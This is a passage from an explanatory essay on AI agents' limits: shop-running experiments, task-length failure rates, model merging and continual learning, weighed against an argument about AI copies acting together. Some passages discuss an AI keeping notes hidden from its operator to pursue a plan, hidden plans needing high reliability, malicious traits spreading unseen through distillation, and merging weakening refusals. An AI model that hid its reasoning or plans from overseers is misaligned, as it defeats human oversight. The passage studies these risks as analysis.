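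The later phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes moving Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and giving it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic compares this requirement to bureaucracy, which gives an organisation a memory of past mistakes.

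Customers could still fool Claudius. It was ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a fixed price, a kind of trade that American law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal then set up the shop in their newsroom, starting with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

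Andon then put a Claude-based agent named Luna in charge of a full-sized shop. Luna managed two human employees, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). About five months after the opening, the budget was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which collects press reports on the shop, quotes a visitor who found it empty on a sunny afternoon, with revenue far below the cost of Luna's tokens. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and five months' rent alone is $37,500. But one of Luna's clerks said it was almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

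By 2026, agents could keep a simulated business going for a year, but no published test shows one doing so in a real shop without human help. Anthropic's shop made money, but staff wrote new rules whenever something went wrong and stepped in when a customer took advantage. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* found that none of its agents made a meaningful profit even with regular intervention.

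### Full context windows and repeated mistakes

Runs may go wrong because models use a long context less well than a short one. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. A person running a shop for months forgets most of what happened and remembers what matters, whereas a model with a long history in its context has to find the relevant line among thousands every time it acts.

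Vending-Bench also checked whether agents failed when their memory filled up. For each model, it compared the average day on which the 30,000-token memory became full with the average day on which sales stopped. The correlation across the nine models was 0.167, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper concluded that growing input can't fully explain the failures.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled. The correlation across the other eight models is about 0.8 (arithmetic). Even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure. A model that sends few messages per simulated day reaches a later date before either event, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway.

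Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, and o3-mini for 34. The amount of text they had to read didn't grow during that time. But a full memory drops its oldest text to make room for new text, so an agent could still fail later because it had lost something it needed and hadn't saved.

Models have since become much better at finding things in long texts. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of finding the right one of eight similar passages in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. But half a million tokens is less than 1% of what an agent writes in a year of Vending-Bench 2. The test prompt also specifies which passage to find, while a shopkeeper has to realise unprompted that a supplier's email from March matters in September.

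A second mechanism is that a model can copy its own mistakes. A language model continues the text in its context, so if that text contains a misreading or a badly formatted command, the most likely continuation may contain another. In o3-mini's worst run, for example, the agent began writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which had no effect, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Each failed command added another example of the wrong format to the context.

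Two agents can do this to each other. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, and found on some mornings that the two had spent the night exchanging increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". To isolate this mechanism, an experiment would have to insert errors into a model's history and compare the result with that from a clean history. Vending-Bench didn't do this, so its transcripts are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

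### A constant chance of failure

METR has studied more generally how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's 2025 study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

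An agent's time horizon limits the length of one connected job, not how long the agent can run. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in one hour or in thirty. It can also do short, unrelated jobs for a month, each in a fresh context, and be as reliable on the last day as on the first.

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a long chain of steps and the agent has to get every one right. If each minute of the task, again in human time, carries the same small chance of a fatal mistake, success falls with length in the way that radioactive atoms decay:

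success = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. With a horizon of 12 hours, it completes a 40-hour task with probability 2^(−3.33), or about 10%.

The formula also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 19 minutes, fairly close to the 15 that METR measured. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it gives 93 minutes, but METR measured only 27 on the same tasks.

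Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*, for how the failure rate changes during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, Hamilton's curve is

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If *k* is below 1, failures become rarer as a task goes on. Hamilton estimates *k* at around 0.6 for AI models, with little change over the years, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the curves for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

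| Length of task | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI models (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 0.01% | 4% | 16% |

The newer curve predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer than the older curve's prediction but still well above the measured 27 minutes. A *k* of about 0.48 would match the measurement, but Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Opus 4.5 is close to the estimates for other models. This puzzles Ord, who suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

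People's lower *k* means they succeed more often on very long tasks than a model with the same horizon. This may be because they are better at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes. However, METR's human results pool people of different abilities, and Ord showed that pooling can produce the same pattern. If half the people fail quickly and half rarely fail, those still working after ten hours are mostly from the second half, so the group's failure rate falls even though no individual's rate has changed. Mixing easy and hard tasks could have a similar effect on the AI results.

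Hidden plans require success rates much higher than 50% or 80%, because a single mistake can expose them. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success, the constant-rate formula gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, and Hamilton's curve gives about 37 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to determine which is right, so nobody knows how long a task today's agents can do with 99% reliability.

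OpenAI's figures on its own research work also suggest that the failure rate falls. In October, its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at 21% of tasks twice as long, but they succeeded at 35%. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may give agents only the more straightforward long ones, but the difference is large.

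Naam's estimate that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes fits the same pattern. If their failure rate per minute were constant, they would reach 50% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, yet they came close to 50% on tasks several times as long. They seem to fail a fair share of even short tasks, and their success rate then falls relatively little as tasks get longer. Many of their failures may therefore come from an unclear request or an early misunderstanding, and never tiring does not make those failures less likely.

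### Restarts, notes and checks

The simplest remedy is to restart the agent with an empty context, much as the employer in Shulman's example restarts a clerk from a rested snapshot. This erases old mistakes along with everything else in the context. For short, separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions, the agent keeps its entire advantage in working hours.

For longer work, the new instance has to read notes left by the old one. In 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never reread any of them. Better ways of carrying information forward can greatly improve performance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it ran in the test's standard software. Willison reports that it scored 99.9% in software that kept its reasoning between steps and condensed the older parts of long sessions.

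Dividing a long job into short ones isn't enough by itself. If an agent has a 12-hour horizon and Hamilton's *k* is 0.6, it has a 24% chance of completing a 40-hour job in a single run. If the job is split into ten four-hour pieces, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each piece right, but only a 3% chance of getting all ten right. Splitting lowers the odds because every fresh start brings back the high failure rate of a task's early stage. If *k* is low only because METR's tasks vary in difficulty, the penalty for splitting would be smaller.

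Checking changes the result. Suppose another instance inspects each piece and the agent redoes whatever it rejects. If the checker never rejects good work, the chance that the finished job is entirely correct depends on how much bad work it misses:

| Share of bad pieces the checker misses | Chance that the whole job is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 14% |
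| All | 3% |

With a perfect checker, the agent is almost certain to complete all ten pieces and needs only about 14 attempts. If the checker misses half of the bad pieces, the job is less likely to succeed than in one uninterrupted run.

A second instance of the same model may well miss many of the first one's mistakes, because it tends to misunderstand the same things. Seymour Cash's job was to stop Claudius from giving money away. Anthropic found that Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and attributes Cash's blind spots to both agents running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80% under Cash, but refunds tripled. The checks that worked best in Project Vend relied on facts outside the model, such as a supplier's real price. Automatic tests provide a similar check on code, which may explain why agents can work alone for longer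 on code than in a shop.

Where no such check exists, a person has to do the checking, and the agent's working hours then depend on that person's. Suppose an agent gets stuck after every four hours of running, and its supervisor works from nine to five on weekdays. Each evening the agent runs until nine, then waits for the supervisor to return. It works 60 hours a week, which is 1.5 times the supervisor's hours, instead of the 4.2 times it would work if it ran nonstop. OpenAI's agents may be in a similar position on longer tasks, where people often have to step in.

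Better models will need less of this help, and the steady year-long runs in Vending-Bench 2 show how quickly that need can shrink. For now, though, agents depend mostly on their operators to stay on task. Anthropic's staff wrote Claudius's procedures and stepped in when its customers got it into trouble. An AI pursuing a plan against its operator would have to manage without such interventions and keep its notes where the operator wouldn't read them.

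## Experiments that average the weights of separately trained models

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes a way of sharing knowledge that only digital minds have. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each study a different dataset, then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. This is faster than passing on knowledge as text, which an agent does when it leaves notes for its successor, much as people do. Hinton says this pooling is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

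The figure is about right if learning means reading. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 4 billion tokens in 70 years. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. This would have taken one chip far too long, so Meta spread the work over thousands.

### Copies that stay in step

Training relies on gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight, which shows how the model's error on a batch of text would change if that weight rose slightly. Suppose *N* copies start with the same weights θ, and each computes a gradient *g* on its own batch. The copies average their gradients and all make the same update,

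new θ = θ − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_N) / *N*,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the batches are equally large, the average error over all the text is the average of the *N* separate errors, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The update is therefore exactly the one that a single learner would make after reading all *N* batches. Every copy ends up with the same weights, and the process repeats.

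Hinton's claim is literally true of this procedure. But the copies never differ by more than one batch, so it is just as accurate to call them one learner running on many chips. They also have to exchange gradients after every step, which for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, means 200 gigabytes per copy. A data centre has the cabling for this, but the connections between copies in different parts of the world are usually too slow.

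### Copies that train apart for a while

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested how long copies can train separately before they need to average. In their method, *k* copies start from the same weights and each takes several hundred steps on its own data. The average change is then

Δ = [(θ_old − θ₁) + … + (θ_old − θ_k)] / *k*.

Subtracting Δ from the old weights gives the plain average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked better than the plain average alone. All the copies then restart from the result. If the copies take only one plain gradient step between averages, the method is the same as the synchronised training above. If they average only once, at the end, it is the kind of merging that most of the later experiments used.

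The main test used a very small language model, with 150 million weights. After some ordinary training, eight copies of it trained for 64,000 more steps, each on web pages about different subjects, and their weights were averaged every 500 steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Text read | Time taken | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
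| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, averaging gradients at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, averaging weights every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, taking eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The copies that averaged 128 times did better than those that averaged 64,000 times. A single copy that took all the steps in sequence did best, because each step could build on the one before, but it needed eight times as long.

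Adding copies soon helped very little. Going from one copy to eight lowered perplexity by 1.21, but going to 64 lowered it by only another 0.06, even though the 64 copies read eight times as much text as the eight. A larger model can probably make use of more copies. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo keeps working as models grow, but thousands of copies still don't learn thousands of times as much as one.

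### How averaging can destroy what both networks know

Copies that average every 500 steps never drift far apart. Networks that have trained separately from the beginning can fail completely when someone averages them, even if they compute the same thing. A tiny network shows why. It has two hidden units and computes

output = *b*₁ relu(*a*₁*x*) + *b*₂ relu(*a*₂*x*),

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

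| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | *x* |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | *x* |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A computes relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*), which equals *x*. For an input of 3 it gives 3 − 0, and for −3 it gives 0 − 3. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its outputs are identical. But averaging the two networks' weights gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the outputs of A and B would give *x*, but this requires running both networks.

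A layer of just ten units has over 3.6 million possible orderings, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights settle on the same one. A shared starting point usually prevents the problem. If both networks start as copies of network A, the first unit already handles positive numbers in both, and a little more training will adjust the weights without changing which unit does what.

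Suppose one copy of A learns to double positive numbers, so its *b*₁ rises from 1 to 2. Another copy learns to double negative numbers, so its *b*₂ falls from −1 to −2. Their average has *b*₁ = 1.5 and *b*₂ = −1.5, so it keeps half of each change and multiplies every number by 1.5. Adding both changes to the original weights instead gives *b*₁ = 2 and *b*₂ = −2, and the network doubles every number.

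Adding the changes works here because the two copies changed different weights. If a third copy had learned to answer zero for positive numbers, its change of −1 to *b*₁ would cancel the first copy's change of +1. Researchers who merge real networks face the same choice between averaging the changes, which weakens each one, and adding them, which lets them interfere with each other.

### Soups, task vectors and reordered units

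*Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings, each time to classify the same photographs, and then averaged the weights of the resulting versions. The best single version was right 80.4% of the time. Averaging all 72 gave about 80.0%, while a "greedy soup", which added a version to the average only if it improved accuracy on separate test images, reached 81.0%. The gain took little extra computation, but the versions were all trained on the same task, whereas Hinton's copies are supposed to learn different things and combine them.

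Ilharco and colleagues merged different lessons in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, and added several of these vectors to the original model:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

merged θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

The factor λ controls how strongly the changes apply. A value of 1/*n* gives the plain average, and 1 gives full addition, as in the doubling example. Ilharco's team merged models that each specialised in one of eight image tasks. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2% at best. The team also trained the language model GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

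*TIES-Merging* (2023), by Yadav, Tam and colleagues, described a method meant to stop the changes from cancelling out. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, determines whether the specialists raise or lower each weight on balance, and averages only the changes in that direction. On the same eight tasks with a smaller version of CLIP, it raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 73.6%. That was still far below the specialists' 90.5% and the 88.9% of one model trained on all eight datasets.

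Networks with different starting points need another method. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, describes a way to reorder one network's units to best match the other's. In the example above, this would mean swapping network B's units back. Ainsworth's team could then average two independently trained image classifiers without losing any performance, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. Later experiments on large language models have mostly avoided the problem by merging only models developed from the same base model.

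### How much of each skill a merged language model keeps

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) merged up to eight specialist versions of Google's PaLM-2, in sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Merging worked better with larger models and with models trained to follow instructions before they specialised. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged specialists in mathematics, coding, other languages, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance in models with 2 or 3 billion weights, and over 90% in models with 8 or 9 billion. A small network probably has less room to store five skills without the weight changes for one interfering with those for another.

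The largest study covers 10,866 merged models, with up to 72 billion weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and code, and merged them in different combinations. The average error followed a simple curve,

error = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*),

where *k* is the number of specialists, *A* shows how much merging can help, and *b* is small. Larger base models have a lower floor. In the median case, six specialists achieved over 90% of the improvement that all nine did.

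If *b* is zero, going from one specialist to nine gives eight-ninths of the improvement that an unlimited number could give. A thousandth specialist from the same nine areas would therefore add almost nothing. According to the theory behind the curve, each specialist's change has a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. Averaging *k* specialists keeps the shared part but shrinks each one's own part to 1/*k* of its size, which dilutes what only one specialist has learned.

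That is a serious problem for the idea that the other copies get whatever one copy learns. The most important case is when one copy among thousands discovers something useful, and plain averaging would almost erase that discovery. The same dilution happens in ordinary training, but the copies go back to their data after each average and can make up for what they lost.

Average scores can also hide the complete loss of a skill. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on eight small language tasks and then merged them. The table gives six of the results for plain averaging with Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

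| What the model has to decide | Specialist's accuracy | Merged model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| Whether two news sentences mean the same | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| Whether two online questions are duplicates | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| Whether a pronoun has been read correctly | 78.9% | 19.7% |

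The merged model retains almost all of the first three skills. On duplicate questions, it does about as well as a model that always answers no. The pronoun result looks even worse, since guessing would score about 50%, but that test has only 71 questions, so the result deserves little weight.

Cao and colleagues found that these failures depended much more on the choice of tasks than on the merging method. Merging failed when the specialists' hidden units represented the same input in very different ways. Conflicts between weight changes, the kind that TIES removes, were poor predictors of failure. If that is right, a better formula for combining weights won't fix the worst cases.

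### Longer training and models from the wild

Copies that had worked separately for a long time would have more to share, but they may be harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared specialist language models after 256 and 2,048 steps of training. The longer training raised the specialists' accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but it lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4 points with every merging method.

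Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* that the effect of overtraining depends heavily on the merging method. They trained five specialists up to five times as long as was best for each one alone. Plain averages of these overtrained specialists scored 14 to 23 points lower, but with TIES, moderate overtraining improved the merged model by 2.5 to 8.7 points, apparently because the method filters out many of the quirks the specialists pick up. These models had at most 4 billion weights, so it isn't clear which result would hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

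In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the specialists themselves and gave each a distinct skill. Copies doing real work would learn overlapping and sometimes contradictory things. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata came closer to this situation in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) by merging models that other people had published. For each of four base models, they collected 12 fine-tuned versions, merged random selections, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method in the study, was the only one that reliably beat the base model and every individual version, and its average gain was generally under 1%.

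TIES barely changed the base models in this study, partly because of its settings. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of the changes and applied them at a tenth of their strength. But they chose those settings after testing alternatives, so stronger settings presumably did worse. Merging the 12 versions did help, so they contained some complementary knowledge, but the methods could extract very little of it.

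### Merging compared with training on all the data

The alternative to merging is to train one model on all the specialist models' data combined. A study by He and colleagues found that the jointly trained model is usually better at the specialists' skills, especially when the skills don't conflict and the developer can balance the data. Merged models retained more of the base model's knowledge, because merging changes the weights less. When Yadav and colleagues merged eight large specialists, the merged model was often better than the jointly trained one at kinds of task that neither had been trained on.

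Wang and colleagues report that merging specialist models performs close to joint training and takes negligible extra computing. That comparison is fair if the specialists already exist, but He and colleagues point out that if a developer has to train them first, both methods take about the same total computing.

Merging is therefore most useful when the data can't be pooled, for instance because it is private, or when separate teams want to work at their own pace. The developer Cohere merged specialist models in this way to make its model Command A. A company whose model copies are collecting experience has little need for merging, because it can save the copies' observations and actions and train the next model on all of them at once. This is slower than Hinton's averaging, but on current evidence it loses less of what the copies learned.

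### Adapters and distillation

The nearest thing to instant skill transfer today is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged. In the commonest kind, called LoRA, the adapter for a table of weights *W* is the product of two thin tables, and the model uses

*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows. The adapter then has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. An operator can load it into any copy of the same base model in moments, and that copy immediately has the whole skill. No human can learn anything this way.

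Adapters interfere with each other when merged. Cao and colleagues took 64 public adapters for Mistral-7B, another language model, and merged 25 random groups of eight. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one skill lost more than 30% of its performance. Only one group stayed within 10% of the originals. An operator can avoid this by keeping the adapters separate and switching between them, but then no instance has all the skills at once.

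An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained for, so the developer has to train it again for the next model. Loading an adapter requires control of the software that runs the model, which an instance normally doesn't have. Since deployed instances don't usually change their weights as they work, any adapter worth loading comes from training that someone else arranged.

Models with different base weights can still learn from each other through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Wang and colleagues used a form of distillation to make their specialists. They took about 235,000 solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had written to problems in mathematics, science and code, and trained another company's models on them. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so it works between rival companies' models, but it requires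 a training run and many examples.

Hinton describes the same process in analog computers, where what a machine has learned depends on the quirks of its own hardware. A newer machine can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which he calls slow and painful. Unrelated digital models face much the same limit. Only models within one family can use the fast kind of sharing, and a population that included most of the world's AIs would contain many families.

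### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transfer more than the developer intends. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

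Harmful traits transferred in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher give malicious answers, the student gave such answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students in the control groups did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message that just any model could learn to decode. Cloud's team offers a mathematical explanation, which assumes that both models start from the same weights and that the teacher has moved slightly away from them. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, and will generally move them closer, whatever the outputs are about.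 The student therefore picks up part of the teacher's weight change, including the part that concerns owls.

Subliminal learning depends on a shared starting point, as merging does, and it gives some support to premise 5, that the copies act together. A developer that trains new models on the outputs of older ones could spread an unwanted motive through a whole family without any sign in the data. The models don't have to plan this, and they don't control it, because the developer decides which outputs to train on. The experiment spread a preference for owls, which is much simpler than a plan to act against people. It shows that a disposition can spread unseen, but the copies would need more than a shared disposition to coordinate what they do and when.

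### Sotala and Valpola's coalescing minds

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) proposed an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would gradually take over some of its work. People could connect their exocortices and share memories while each kept a separate train of thought. To share memory stored in the connections between neurons, they wrote, the system would have to combine the changes each train of thought produced. This is close to what Hinton describes, and copies in a synchronised training run already combine their changes.

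Two different people are more like networks A and B. Their brains grew separately, and no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and an exocortex to learn the meaning of each other's signals through experience, probably over months or years, and they don't suggest averaging two brains. The merging experiments suggest they were right to expect the process to be slow. Copies of one emulated person would be much easier to combine because they share a starting point, though this advantage might shrink the longer they lived apart.

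The main benefit described in the paper is that an economist who merged with a physicist could notice a connection that takes deep knowledge of both fields, which neither would have known to look for. The finding that merged models do well on tasks they weren't trained on is slight evidence for this kind of benefit. But the tests were mostly standard benchmarks, and the merged public models gained less than 1%. None of these experiments tested whether a merged model could make a discovery that needed two specialists' knowledge. They also merged trained skills, and a mind's memories of particular events may be harder to combine.

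Sotala and Valpola also asked whether minds could share knowledge without sharing values. Subliminal learning shows that a model can pick up a preference from data unrelated to that preference. Merging can instead lose a value while keeping much of the knowledge. Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialists, one of which had learned to refuse harmful requests. Among their largest models, those merged by plain averaging refused at most 25.5% of such requests, and only 6% when the specialists had trained longest. Those merged with TIES refused at most 68.5%.

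This weakens the paper's idea that minds with different goals could form an alliance by merging. Each would take on the other's goals, and neither could later betray the agreement because they would be one mind. But if merging can dilute a goal as it diluted those refusals, an AI couldn't count on its goal surviving the merger. It would have to test the merged mind before giving up its separate existence, and for today's models, the company that runs them would control both the merger and the test.

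## Deployed models that do not learn from their work

Researchers can only merge copies whose weights differ, and the weights of a deployed language model stay fixed. If 10,000 instances spend a day on 10,000 different jobs, their weights are the same in the evening as in the morning. The instances lose what they worked out when their sessions end, which *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

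A chatbot can seem to remember a user from last week because the company's software saved text from earlier conversations and put some of it into the new context, without changing the model's weights. Telling a model that it did well doesn't change its weights either, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

Companies have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. If every piece of feedback changed them, hostile users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users might gradually undo its original training. Safety tests would also lose much of their value, because they apply to the weights that were tested. Companies also need fewer chips when all customers use the same weights, because one chip can answer many customers at once. Much of that advantage would be lost if each customer had a different version.

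These models lack continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn from new experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. Until models have it, the premise that every copy gets what one copy learns depends on a person or a program transferring the lesson.

### Patel's argument about AI as a worker

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that this gap limits what AI can do in the economy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated their work five out of ten, and it did not improve, whereas his human editors got better because they noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked.

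Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try to play and leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Models do improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph became useful, but by the following session it had retained nothing about his style.

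Patel therefore guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

But he also thinks that AI with this ability would advance very quickly. Its copies could take different jobs across the economy and merge what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He argues that it might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if nobody improved the algorithms further. This is a problem for the capped-capability argument, because an AI that learned no faster than a person, but had thousands of working lives to learn from, wouldn't stay under the cap for long.

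In a reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. He expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, which is enough for over 3,000 human lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and the same amount of computing, it would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt thinks the first AI to learn that well from little experience may need far more computing than a person does, which would slow this down.

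By *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected a more gradual change. Some laboratory would release a weak early form of continual learning, its rivals would copy it, and reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything the others had not. He suspected that the returns follow a power law. For example, if the remaining mistakes fell with the tenth root of the number of instances, halving them would take about a thousand times as many instances.

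The two essays are easier to reconcile if one separates the number of instances from the variety of their work. Pooling what a thousand instances learn in a thousand occupations would broaden an AI's abilities quite quickly, because the lessons are mostly different. Even a million instances in one occupation would mostly learn the same things, so pooling would take the AI only slowly beyond the best people in that field.

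### Whether long contexts and notes could be enough

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the need for continual learning in an interview with Patel (2026). Pretraining already gives a model far wider knowledge than any person has, and he described learning within the context window as a slightly weaker, shorter-term version of how people learn on the job. He thought the two together may be enough for his "country of geniuses". He also thought there was a good chance that laboratories would solve continual learning within a year or two.

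Amodei's best evidence is programming. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reads the code into its context and within minutes knows what a new employee might take six months to learn. Patel answered that code is a special case, because it is already a written record of nearly everything a programmer needs. Amodei thought a model could learn a video editor's job in much the same way, by studying past edits and audience reactions and asking the staff questions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a job has been, or could be, written down.

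The size of the context matters too. A person would need about 50 hours, a little over a working week, to read a million tokens. An agent that runs a simulated vending business for a year writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Patel pointed out that context windows had hardly grown in two years and that models seemed to get worse as they filled up. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said nothing prevents longer contexts from working.

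*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how notes could compensate for a model's inability to learn from its work. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which go into every later context, and longer documentation, which later instances can search. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories. At ten tasks a day, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then a new model may be out, which inherits the notes and can condense them.

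This mostly describes current practice, and the essay says it doesn't work very well yet. To write a good note, a model has to judge which of its information a fresh instance will lack and how that instance will react to the note. Some models have also brought up saved notes where they were irrelevant. The essay proposes training models directly in note-writing, by scoring a model on how well later instances do with its notes.

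Greenblatt's answer to Patel relies on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. He thinks people learn their jobs roughly this way, by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Current AI is worse at judging its own work and needs many more examples, but he sees these as differences of degree. In the same discussion, one *AI 2027* writer predicted that developers would retrain models on recent work every week and eventually every day, until AI researchers found something better. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028.

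The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks continual learning matters less than Patel supposes. In his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says he believes that models at roughly today's level would transform the economy without it. He may be right about the economy, but premise 4 of the capped argument is about learning that spreads.

### Tests of learning on the job

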